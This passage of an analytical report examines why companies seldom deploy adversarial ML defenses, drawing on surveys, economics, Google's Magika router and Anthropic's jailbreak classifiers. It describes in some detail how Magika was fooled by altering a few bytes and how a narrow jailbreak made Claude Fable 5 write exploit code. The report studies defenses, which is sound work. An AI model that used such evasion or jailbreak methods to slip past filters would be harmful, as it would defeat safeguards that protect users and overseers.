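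Some calculations in favor of defenses leave out p, the chance that someone attacks. *CivicShield* (2026) estimates that protecting a government chatbot with 100,000 queries a month would cost $1,100 to $5,500 a month. If an incident costs $10,000, the defense pays for itself by preventing one every two to nine months. *CivicShield* argues that this is easy because attacks on undefended systems succeed more than 90% of the time. But that figure is t, the chance that an attack works once someone tries it, so it doesn't show how likely an attack is in the next nine months.

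A company that doesn't know p can wait and see. Böhme and Moore (2010) modeled a defender who faces 25 possible threats and an attacker who always picks the cheapest one. When the defender was moderately uncertain which threat that was, and had to buy all protection at the start, the best choice was 12 defenses, which earned a return of 31%. A defender who could add protection later did best by starting with nine. That defender suffered attacks in 6.1% of rounds instead of 2.4%, but earned a return of 53%. The costs were hypothetical, but the model shows that accepting some attacks can be sensible even when defenses exist.

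However, Böhme and Moore assume that the defender learns from every attack which weakness to fix. A company that cannot recognize an evasion learns nothing from it and may keep waiting while it loses money. Waiting is therefore much easier to justify for a bank that investigates disputed transfers than for the companies in Mink and colleagues' interviews, none of which monitored for attacks.

### Attackers who respond to weakness

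Raff and colleagues treat p as fixed, but attackers choose their targets partly by how well others defend themselves. When British banks introduced PINs for card payments, fraud in shops fell, but thieves moved to foreign cash machines and to payments without the card present. Böhme and Moore write that the banks had not foreseen how quickly this would happen. A company that sees few attacks today may just be harder to attack than another target, and p could rise when that target improves its defenses.

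In Samsinger and colleagues' model, an attacker who risks almost nothing will attack whenever there is a slight chance of success, which would push p up to the share of inputs the attacker can influence. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) explains why this often does not happen. An attacker who targets people in bulk needs a profit on average. Knowing a dog's name may occasionally open its owner's bank account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs costs more than the information is worth. This argument applies better to a small company with an unusual model than to a bank where one successful method works on thousands of accounts.

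In *On the Economics of Adversarial Machine Learning*, Merkle, Samsinger and colleagues found that some cheap attacks that others had dismissed as irrelevant in practice were worthwhile for the attacker. They also found that a rational defender would hide as much as possible about its systems.

Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, measured how much an attacker gains from knowing whether a model is defended. They ran nine attacks that use a stand-in model against image classifiers. On small photographs, attacks on undefended models reduced accuracy by about 49 percentage points more with an undefended stand-in than with the best defended one. Against defended models, a defended stand-in worked better, by about five points or more. While defenses remain rare, an attacker who assumes that the target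 has none will usually be right.

### Losses that fall on other people

A company that uses the formula will normally count only its own losses in r, which can leave out most of the damage. According to the ECB, credit transfer fraud cost €2.2 billion in the EEA in 2024, and customers bore about 85% of it. Suppose a successful attack does 100 times as much damage as an ordinary error, and the bank bears 15% of that damage but the full cost of ordinary errors. Its r is then 15 instead of 100. If 0.01% of inputs are attacks, the largest loss of accuracy the bank would accept falls from 0.9 points to 0.14. The bank might therefore reject a robust model that would benefit it and its customers taken together.

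Anderson and Moore write in *The Economics of Information Security* that systems are prone to fail when the people guarding them do not suffer the consequences. In their example, hospital directors and insurers buy medical records systems, but leaks harm patients. A hospital might likewise reject differential privacy to keep a diagnostic model accurate, since membership inference harms patients more than the hospital.

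Shifting losses to customers does not always benefit the company either. American banks generally had to refund disputed card payments, whereas British banks could often claim that their cash machines were secure and the customer was mistaken. Yet British banks spent more on security and suffered more fraud. Anderson and Moore attribute this to staff becoming careless because they knew nobody would take complaints seriously.

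Britain now makes payment firms refund most victims of scams that trick them into sending money. The Payment Systems Regulator reports that losses from these scams fell by an estimated £73 million a year, and that the firms with the most fraud beforehand improved most. After the firms' extra costs, the estimated net benefit was £17 million to £29 million. Frontier Economics considers the refund rule a key reason for the fall, though its evaluation covers only the first year. These scams deceive people more than models, and firms can fight them without adversarial training. But the result suggests that payment firms spent too little on preventing fraud when customers bore more of the losses, and the same could be true of companies that leave their models undefended.

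## Where defenses have been adopted

A few organizations do defend their models against adversarial attacks. If they have something in common that other firms lack, it may help explain why the others have no defenses.

### Which organizations take more precautions

The broadest comparison comes from the survey of 139 practitioners by Grosse and colleagues. Their ordinal regression, which tests several possible predictors of a ranked outcome at once, shows how strongly four factors were linked to the number of security measures, from zero to seven, that an organization used for its AI. A positive coefficient means more measures:

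| Predictor | Coefficient | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumventions the respondent had seen | 0.18 | 0.04 to 0.32 | 0.012 |
| Expected risk of an attack within 12 months | 0.20 | 0.04 to 0.35 | 0.013 |
| Maturity of AI projects, from first plans to years in production | 0.15 | 0.05 to 0.25 | 0.004 |
| Organization size | 0.01 | −0.08 to 0.09 | 0.87 |

The differences are moderate. By a rough calculation from the coefficients, respondents who rated the risk of an attack as very high had one or two more measures than otherwise similar respondents who rated it as very low. The result for organization size is less conclusive than it looks, because the confidence interval is consistent with the largest organizations having about one more measure than the smallest.

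The measures respondents could tick were documentation, guidelines, "mitigations", fail-safe plans, a human in the loop, incident response and security testing, most of which are not adversarial defenses. Adversarial training would presumably fall under "mitigations" and count for one point, the same as a written guideline. A company with thorough paperwork and an undefended model could therefore score higher than one with a robust model and no paperwork.

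The regression also can't show what caused what. Seeing a circumvention may lead a company to write an incident plan, but a company with an incident plan is also more likely to notice and record a circumvention. Only five of the 24 respondents who had seen one described an adversarial attack, so this predictor largely reflects data breaches and other ordinary incidents. Companies with no models in production have little need for an incident plan, which could explain the link with maturity. Finally, each respondent answered all the questions, and a security-minded person might remember more incidents, expect more attacks and know of more measures.

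Grosse and colleagues tested knowledge of adversarial machine learning separately from the regression. The 40 respondents who had this knowledge reported 3.5 measures on average, compared with 2.7 for the other 99. The p-value for this difference is 0.0024 in the main text but 0.05 in the appendix. The test statistic in the appendix fits the larger value, so the evidence that knowledgeable people work at better-prepared organizations is borderline.

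### The team in military intelligence

Only one of the 21 participants in the study by Mink and colleagues had implemented an adversarial defense, and the paper does not identify which one. The most likely candidate is the data scientist in military intelligence, who worked with classified data and had six years' experience. No other participant had been assigned work on adversarial attacks or had expert colleagues.

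The data scientist thought that commercial companies had other concerns, citing Facebook, which wants to keep users on its platform. But people on the same military projects also disagreed about the threat. The data scientist's team routinely encountered attacks but had to tell outside data providers, "No, this is real."

The effect of facing attackers is hard to separate from the effect of having experts, because a team without experts might have mistaken the same attacks for bad data. One participant, who worked in a well-defended field, still put the cost of defense at millions of dollars a year.

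### A malware filter in Gmail

Google has deployed an adversarial defense in the system that checks Gmail attachments for malware. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) describes the attack that prompted the defense and the alternatives the researchers rejected. All ten researchers worked at Google or Google DeepMind, and Milad Nasr also led the study that broke 12 defenses for language models.

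Google can't run its most advanced scanners on every attachment because they are slow and expensive. It divides the work into three steps:

1. A fast scan looks for obvious signs of known malware.
2. If the scan finds nothing, a router identifies the type of file.
3. The router sends the file to a scanner that specializes in that type, such as PDF documents or Windows programs.

The router relies partly on Magika, Google's small, open-source neural network. Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, 512 each from the beginning, middle and end. Google adopted it because it identified files better than hand-written rules, letting 11% more files reach specialized scanners for malicious documents. Magika's developers had said openly that they did not design it to withstand attacks.

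If Magika mistakes a malicious PDF for another type of file, the PDF goes to a scanner that doesn't look for PDF malware, so the attacker doesn't have to fool the specialized PDF scanner. The version of Magika in Gmail was identical to the public one, so an attacker could use the model's gradient to calculate, on their own computer, how to alter a PDF to cause this mistake.

Changing five bytes fooled Magika on 90% of files but would have broken some of them. The researchers therefore changed only bytes that don't affect what a file does, such as comments in a PDF. Changing 13 of these bytes fooled Magika on 90% of files across seven common formats, and larger changes fooled it every time.

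They also sent a malicious PDF through Gmail to a second account of their own, and Gmail delivered it. Besides fooling Magika, they had to choose malware that popular antivirus programs missed, get past an older file-type detector, and remove the ".pdf" ending, because Gmail also uses file names to route attachments. A file without an ending still opened correctly on one version of Linux, but on other systems the recipient might have to restore the ending first.

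This attack is an exception to the argument that real attackers have easier options than gradients. Changing a few bytes to send malware to the wrong scanner takes much less work than hiding what it does from a good one. However, Google's own researchers demonstrated the attack, and their demonstration is not evidence that criminals had used it.

The researchers then tested several defenses against an attacker who doesn't have the production model and has to train stand-ins:

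| Defense | Result under attack | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain Magika and keep the new version secret | 35% of ten-byte attacks succeed with one stand-in, and far more with several | Almost none |
| Read secretly chosen parts of the file | Over 90% of attacks succeed if the attacker trains enough stand-ins | Almost none |
| Adversarial training | Helps only until the attacker changes more bytes than the training allowed for | Accuracy falls from 99% to 97% when training allows for ten bytes, and below 90% for 15 |
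| Scramble the bytes with a secret key | 20% of 50-byte attacks succeed, even with 512 stand-ins | Less than a microsecond per file and a little accuracy |

Google deployed the last of these defenses in Magika, its model for recognizing file types. The defense borrows from AES, a standard encryption method that scrambles data in repeated rounds. Full encryption would make the bytes look random and leave the model nothing to learn from, so Google applies only one round. A model trained on the scrambled bytes can still recognize file types, but an attacker without the key can't tell how changing a byte will alter the model's input.

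The main figures overstate the improvement. Nasr and colleagues report that changing 13 bytes fooled the model 90% of the time before the defense, while changing 50 bytes fooled it 20% of the time afterwards, but the first attacker has the exact model and the second does not. Part of the gain comes from no longer publishing the model that Gmail uses. Scrambling adds protection mainly against someone who trains many stand-in models. It would not stop an attacker who had the key, and someone who tested files directly against the production model would succeed more than 20% of the time. Malware authors can also change as many bytes as they like, and changing a large number at random sometimes fools the defended model.

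Google accepted these weaknesses because it only wanted to make Magika hard enough to fool that the router would no longer be the weakest part of the system.

Adversarial training reduced accuracy too much. If the router handled 100 million files a day, a loss of two percentage points would mean misidentifying two million more files, nearly all of them harmless. The researchers also expected determined attackers to use the same training method on their own substitute models.

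Magika had no defense before this, even though its developers knew about adversarial examples. Magika's description invited other researchers to look for them, and Yanick Fratantonio, who led the team that built it, later helped to attack it. Google also had plenty of money and security staff. Magika got a defense once researchers had shown the attack working on Gmail itself and offered a fix that cost almost nothing. Because the demonstration and the fix came from the same project, the case can't show whether Google would have acted on the demonstration if the only available defense had been expensive.

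Other security products rely more on measures around the model, as Facebook does with its layered spam detection.

### Filters on Claude

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on the drawbacks of defending a language model against jailbreaks. Its main tool is a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for dangerous content. Anthropic trains them from a "constitution", a written list of what to allow and block.

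According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the first version added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. It also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 additional refusals.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a two-stage design, somewhat like Gmail's scanners, that used only 3.5% as much computation as the previous system. A very simple classifier monitors every exchange, and a larger one, built from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, provides the second check. If the previous system was the one that added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model, the new one adds less than 1%.

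The new system refused 0.05% of queries. Testers found no universal jailbreak (a single method that works across many harmful requests) that got the system to answer all eight test questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

Anthropic accepted far more interference when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The model's classifiers flag requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model by training another one on its answers. A weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers flagged requests instead, and the user is told. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

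Some of the flagged requests were dangerous, and users still got an answer, so that figure isn't a rate of wrongful refusals. It also can't be compared directly with the rate of one query in 2,000, since a session can contain many queries. But Anthropic acknowledged that the classifiers caught harmless requests and said it had deliberately tuned them to be cautious.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes classifiers that block dangerous and ambiguous requests, as well as a band of probably harmless ones that Anthropic calls a safety margin. A jailbreak that slightly shifts a classifier's judgment may then unlock only something in this band, such as routine debugging. A wider margin makes the defense harder to defeat but inconveniences more legitimate users.

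The safety margin was widest in biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, so even a question about a blood test result could go to a weaker model instead. Developing more precise classifiers first would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

In August, after experts helped rewrite the constitution, Anthropic cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85% in its tests. It still blocked requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Fable 5 remained unusable for professional drug development.

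The defense also required more staff. In the month before the launch, Anthropic moved people from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on cybersecurity safeguards. It also began to keep business customers' data for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. Customers with confidential data may mind this more than an occasional refusal.

### What happened when the filters failed

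Before the launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and found none, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower bypass that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

The US government learned of their report and imposed export controls on June 12, three days after the launch. The controls required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic couldn't immediately check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Most users had to wait until July 1 to use Fable 5 again.

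Anthropic considered the bypass minor because every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration. It still trained a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time, but that classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

Anthropic therefore lost nearly three weeks of general access to its newest models because of a minor failure. This gave it a much stronger financial reason to fix the problem quickly than a company has when the losses from a weak defense fall mostly on other people.

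Anthropic has kept the classifiers and runs them on every request to Fable 5 and its successors, Fable 5.1 and 5.2. It blocks some requests, including attempts to extract the model's reasoning, without offering a weaker model. It has also delayed products for safety reasons. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic held back its Mythos model for four months.

In November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, says the pause is meant to ensure that safety and security measures keep up with development. Separately, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, attributes this delay mainly to work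 on securing the model and improving its alignment.

Most companies treat adversarial defenses as optional additions to a finished product, but Anthropic now requires them before releasing at least its most capable models. It does so partly because the possible harm is so large. The company believes that Fable 5 could help someone develop a biological weapon.

Anthropic may also benefit commercially from its reputation for safety. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argues that responsible practices attract employees and pressure competitors to follow. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he adds that customers sometimes respond similarly. A bank, by contrast, is unlikely to win many customers by advertising a robust fraud classifier.

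Anthropic's practice may not be typical of other developers. FAR.AI's estimates of the cost of a reliable jailbreak suggest that the level of protection varies widely among developers. These classifiers are meant to detect misuse by the person making the request, which is a different problem from protecting a user's own assistant from prompt injection.

### What the adopters have in common

| | Military intelligence team | Gmail | Anthropic |
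|---|---|---|---|
| Visible attackers | Met adversarial attacks routinely | Faced malware constantly, and saw its own researchers fool Magika | Had found large-scale attempts to copy Claude, and received reports of bypasses |
| People responsible | A team with experts in both fields | Google researchers and Gmail engineers | Dedicated safeguards staff |
| Budget | Specialists, despite tight budgets | Research staff at a very large company | Doubled its cybersecurity safeguards staff before launch |
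| Cost it accepted | Not reported | Less than a microsecond per file and slightly lower accuracy | Harmless requests sent to a weaker model, and delayed releases |

All three organizations deal with people trying to defeat their systems. This and the survey by Grosse and colleagues favor the explanation that practitioners leave models undefended because attacks seem irrelevant to them.

But facing attackers is not enough to make an organization adopt defenses. Gmail had faced malware for years and still relied on an undefended router until researchers showed that attackers could get in through it. The banking manager interviewed by Mink and colleagues also worked in a field with many fraudsters, but relied on a security team that had no contact with the modelers' projects.

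Unlike this bank, each adopter had people who understood adversarial attacks working directly with people who could change the product. This supports the organizational explanation's point about separate teams more than its point about money. Anthropic seems to have found the budget once it saw the need, since it moved staff to safeguards because it wanted to release a model that it considered dangerous without them.

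These cases give less support to the explanation that practitioners see security as another field. All three organizations had experts, so knowledge may well be necessary, but Magika's developers already knew about its weakness when Google put it into Gmail.

The drawbacks of defenses influenced which one the adopters chose more than whether they adopted one. Google rejected adversarial training because it reduced accuracy, and found a defense with smaller drawbacks. Anthropic accepted many false alarms to avoid delaying the model's release, then worked to reduce them. Neither company required an unbreakable defense, so the repeated failures of published defenses did not deter them.

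These are only three cases, and two come from companies with some of the world's best AI researchers. An ordinary bank can't assign a research team to invent a defense that has almost no drawbacks. It could try Google's, because the code is public, but Nasr and colleagues suspect that scrambling works for Magika because file types differ so much. They doubt it would work as well where the patterns are subtler, as in fraud. Such a bank's choices are closer to the ones Google rejected.

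## Whether training, tools or law would change practice

A company without research teams like Google's and Anthropic's would need outside help or pressure to protect its models. Which kind depends on why the defenses are missing. If practitioners don't know about the attacks, training should help. If they know but find defenses too hard to use, they need better tools. If nobody asks them for a defense, a law could require one. But if a model really is an unlikely target, there is little reason to push the company to defend it.

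### Security advocates in machine learning teams

Mink and colleagues recommend that machine learning teams have security advocates, or "champions". A champion is an enthusiast who makes colleagues aware of security problems and gets them talking to the security department. A company can hire a champion, or support and reward an employee who already cares about security. At the bank, the champion might be a modeler who asks the data engineers how soon a disputed transfer can end up in the training data.

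The evidence for champions comes from software engineering, where earlier studies found that they improved awareness and led teams to adopt more mitigations. However, many of those developers already knew about common vulnerabilities and how to fix them, whereas most of Mink and colleagues' participants had not understood at least one basic idea about adversarial attacks before the interview. Champions may therefore have a harder job in machine learning, because they would have to work out what their colleagues should do rather than remind them of something they already know how to do.

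Mink and colleagues acknowledge that champions may lack the expertise or resources to build defenses, so they also recommend a specialist role. For companies that can't afford a specialist, they suggest having someone on the security team who understands machine learning fairly well. This person could at least handle simple measures, such as removing sensitive records from the training data. This cheaper option might therefore lead to more mitigations but few adversarial defenses.

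Appointing an expert can also backfire if everyone else then stops thinking about security. Mink and colleagues therefore want companies to set aside time for vulnerability checks in every project, as Microsoft did for ordinary software, and to assign each task to a named person. Assigning the tasks would also address the problem that nobody is responsible for defending the model.

One recommendation is that universities and online courses teach adversarial attacks in required introductory classes, with as much attention to defenses as to attacks. This would reach people who never take a master's degree. But the three participants who had studied the topic at university couldn't describe a defense, so more courses of the same kind would probably achieve little.

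### A hacking exercise for students

Kakkad and colleagues tried one kind of training, the capture-the-flag challenge, in which players solve a security puzzle to reveal a hidden code. They built two challenges and gave 15 students 15 minutes for each.

In the easier challenge, players type sentences that a text classifier adds to its training data, until the classifier is at least 80% confident about six test cases. In the harder one, a bakery's chatbot learns from its customers' messages, and players have to mislead it until it interprets orders for the best-selling cookie as something else. This poisoning attack exploits the same weakness as the attack on the bank, since both systems retrain on what their users do.

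Twelve students solved the easier challenge, but nobody solved the harder one, so no student completed the attack that the exercise was meant to teach. About half still thought 15 minutes had been enough. Neither challenge involved defending a model.

The students rated several statements before and after the challenges. Afterwards, more of them disagreed that machine learning and security were unrelated, and more thought that such challenges were a good way to learn about machine learning. Their interest in machine learning did not change, and they became slightly less enthusiastic about using the challenges to learn security. The study had no comparison group, and after half an hour on the challenges the students could probably guess which answers the researchers hoped for.

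These students were also unlike the practitioners who most need training. Kakkad and colleagues advertised for "security or CTF [capture the flag] enthusiasts." Ten of the 15 specialized in information security and only two in AI, and about 93% had done CTF challenges before. None of the 12 professionals surveyed in the same paper mentioned these challenges as a way to keep up with threats, so an employer would probably have to assign them. The study ended after an hour, so it cannot show whether anyone went on to protect a model.

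### Defenses built into familiar tools

Many participants in Mink and colleagues' study said it would help immensely if the libraries and cloud platforms they already used included defenses. One thought that a mention in a library as popular as TensorFlow would also make more people aware of the attacks. Built-in defenses have an advantage over training because people could use them without reading a research paper.

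Practitioners rarely use the specialized libraries that already exist, and some of these libraries would not protect a model by themselves. CleverHans and Foolbox, for example, mainly generate attacks, so they help a team test a model but do not make it less vulnerable.

Boenisch and colleagues suggest that practitioners avoid these libraries partly because many are hard to use, poorly documented and suited only to specific situations. They recommend providing working code examples, which developers tend to follow closely. They also propose an authority to certify the security of third-party machine learning software, as already happens for operating systems and database servers.

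Experiments with ordinary software give some support to built-in protection. Boenisch and colleagues cite a laboratory study by Jain and Lindqvist in which a suitable programming interface led developers to make choices that protected users' privacy. But they also cite Naiakshina and colleagues, who concluded from password experiments that a good interface isn't enough if developers have to turn on the protection themselves. Anthropic's filters apply to every user of Fable 5 because Anthropic runs them by default.

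Monitoring is a better candidate for a default defense than adversarial training because it can run outside the model without changing its accuracy. Mink and colleagues recommend light monitoring for now, while researchers look for defenses that reduce accuracy less. For example, a cloud provider could alert a customer when one account sends a suspicious series of queries.

Monitoring would still require someone to read the alerts, and the stored queries could contain private data. Its main benefit may be to give managers some evidence about whether anyone is attacking their models.

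Earlier research on security tools found that people were most likely to adopt one when they heard about it from colleagues or their own organization. None of Mink and colleagues' participants had heard about a tool for adversarial attacks this way, which is an argument for combining better tools with people who promote them at work.

### Security forms and a shared website

*Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* proposes the easier step of adding a security section to the forms that developers use to describe their work, such as Model Cards (for models) and Datasheets for Datasets (for training data). A datasheet at the bank could state that fraud labels are unreliable until customers have had time to dispute their transfers. This would warn the modelers about poisoning, which the data engineers might never do in person.

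The main problem is that many developers don't fill in the existing forms. The paper cites a 2022 study by Liang and colleagues, in which fewer than half of the models had a card, even though developers were encouraged to write one. Fewer than 20% of the cards had anything in the section on risks, limitations and biases. If developers treated a security section the same way, fewer than one model in ten would have anything written in it. In a survey of 146 practitioners about ordinary software, lack of time was the main reason for poor documentation. Practitioners also give it as a reason for not building defenses.

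Gekker and colleagues consider a shared website, or "resource hub", the most cost-effective of 68 possible projects in AI security. It would collect trustworthy tools and guidance, mark outdated ones, and include a short "Start here" section for developers who are not security experts. One person or a small team could start it.

To produce the ranking, experts at a workshop with 14 participants rated each project's importance from 1 to 5. The researchers converted these ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 points, so that a 5 counted ten times as much as a 4. Seven other experts rated the effort each project would take, and the researchers counted how many similar efforts already existed. They then calculated:

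cost-effectiveness = average importance / (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

Adding 1 accounts for the new project, which the formula assumes will contribute as much as each existing one.

The hub had the highest cost-effectiveness score, 2.29, because the experts thought it would take little effort and the researchers found few similar projects. Its average importance was only 8.75 points, the lowest of the 20 projects with published scores. A national strategy to deter attacks on AI companies had the highest importance, at 46.89 points, but scored 0.18 for cost-effectiveness.

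The hub's first place also depends on a single expert's rating. The published average and standard deviation fit only one set of ratings, in which 12 experts gave it one 5, one 4, five 3s, four 2s and one 1. The 5 contributed 100 of the 105 points. Without it, the hub's cost-effectiveness would fall to about 0.12, far below the tenth-place project's 0.51.

A hub may still be worth building, since it is cheap. But the agenda focuses on the most advanced AI systems and on threats such as foreign governments, so its ranking is weak evidence of what would help a bank with a small fraud classifier. Practitioners would also have to look for the hub, and those who think of security as another field have no reason to.

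### What data protection law changed

A law could reach companies that ignore voluntary advice. One precedent is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed the use of personal data since May 2018. When Boenisch and colleagues asked the 64 respondents who worked in the EU how much the GDPR had changed their machine learning work, most said not at all.

Respondents mostly described changes to data storage, access control, anonymization and documentation. One had "checked some boxes in AWS", Amazon's cloud service. Very few mentioned changes to the models, although one could no longer use many of the features that earlier models relied on.

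This suggests that companies respond to a law with familiar measures and do not change their models. The evidence is weaker than it looks, however, because 23 of the 63 respondents in the statistical comparison worked with data unrelated to people, which the law does not cover. Respondents who worked with personal data reported significantly more change. The published test statistics imply that a random respondent from this group would report more change than one who worked with non-personal data about 75% of the time, counting ties as half.

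Many respondents may also have started working with machine learning too recently to know what practice was like before the law, so they would not have noticed even a large change. In the whole sample, 49 of 83 people had worked with machine learning for three years or less, and the survey took place just over two years after the law took effect.

Respondents who were unsure how to comply worried most often about the right to be forgotten, which lets people have their data deleted. Many didn't know how to implement it in machine learning. Practitioners could have the same trouble complying with a law on adversarial attacks, since even researchers have few defenses that withstand attacks.

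### The EU AI Act and the British code

Unlike the GDPR, the EU's AI Act of 2024 explicitly mentions adversarial attacks. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to change their behavior or performance. Where appropriate, their defenses must include measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. A company that violates these rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

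However, the Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring and credit scoring but makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. The bank would therefore have to protect the model that decides on loans to individuals but not the fraud classifier, even though thieves have a reason to attack the classifier. Most systems already on the market when the rules take effect are also exempt, unless their design changes significantly.

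The EU has postponed the rules for high-risk uses, which were due to apply in August 2026. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that a new regulation moved the date to December 2, 2027, without changing the core obligations. Other high-risk systems, mainly AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, have until August 2028, which fits the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, a commentary from a research project, adds that the changes simplify obligations for smaller organizations. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has mainly given itself more time.

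One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. Article 15 doesn't specify how well a model must resist attacks. Companies can show that they comply by following an officially recognized standard, but the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their original 2025 deadline and were still drafting the cybersecurity standard near the end of that year.

The content of that standard could matter more than the date. If it requires only a documented risk assessment, a company could comply without any adversarial defense. If it sets a minimum robust accuracy, some companies would have to accept more errors on ordinary inputs, although Article 15 also requires an appropriate level of accuracy. The phrase "where appropriate" permits either approach.

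Britain has chosen voluntary guidance. The government published its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* in January 2025, and the standards body ETSI turned it into a technical specification that April. The two approaches differ in several ways:

| | EU AI Act, Article 15 | British code |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding, with fines | Voluntary |
| Systems covered | High-risk uses, such as credit scoring | AI systems in general, except those built only for research |
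| What it asks for | Measures against poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality, where appropriate | Staff training, analysis of threats such as poisoning and membership inference, security tests before release, and monitoring |
| Start | December 2027 or August 2028 | January 2025 |
| The bank's fraud classifier | Exempt | Covered |

The code covers more of the reasons practitioners give for having no defenses, including ignorance of the attacks and a lack of testing. But companies that choose to follow it probably care about security already. The code might have more influence through contracts, since practitioners take security courses when clients insist. A client wouldn't need to know much about the attacks to ask a supplier to follow the code.

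### How to test a remedy

None of these studies measured whether a remedy led anyone to deploy an adversarial defense. Research on responsible AI has a similar gap. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of practitioners, of which 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. It found that companies increasingly use toolkits and guidelines, but practitioners still lack training and support from their organizations.

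A cloud provider could test training and tools together. Suppose it recruits 560 companies whose models outsiders can query, and randomly assigns 140 to each of these groups:

- a short course on attacks against the company's type of model
- a defense that the company can turn on with one click
- both the course and the defense
- neither

After six months, the provider would check which deployed models had any adversarial defense running and, with the companies' permission, attack the models to test whether the defenses worked. If the true adoption rate were 5% in one group, about the rate among Mink and colleagues' participants, and 15% in another, the study would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

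If the course alone raised adoption, ignorance would have been a barrier. If adoption rose only when companies got both the course and the defense, neither training nor tools would be enough alone. If adoption did not change, the companies probably had other reasons, such as cost or a belief that nobody would attack them. The provider could also turn the defense on by default for another 140 companies and record how many turned it off. This would show how many companies reject a defense after trying it, which interviews with people who have never used one cannot show.

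The AI Act's exception for fraud detection could help researchers measure the law's effect. They could compare the share of credit-scoring models and fraud classifiers that have adversarial defenses at the same banks, before and after December 2027. Suppose the share rose from 5% to 30% for credit scoring and from 5% to 10% for fraud. If both shares would have risen equally without the law, the law accounts for 20 of the 25 percentage points gained in credit scoring.

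Banks might protect both kinds of model with the same tools, which would make the law's effect look smaller than it was. They may also start preparing well before the deadline, so researchers would need to make the first count soon. Deng and colleagues suggest that regulators should use the signal from an expected law.
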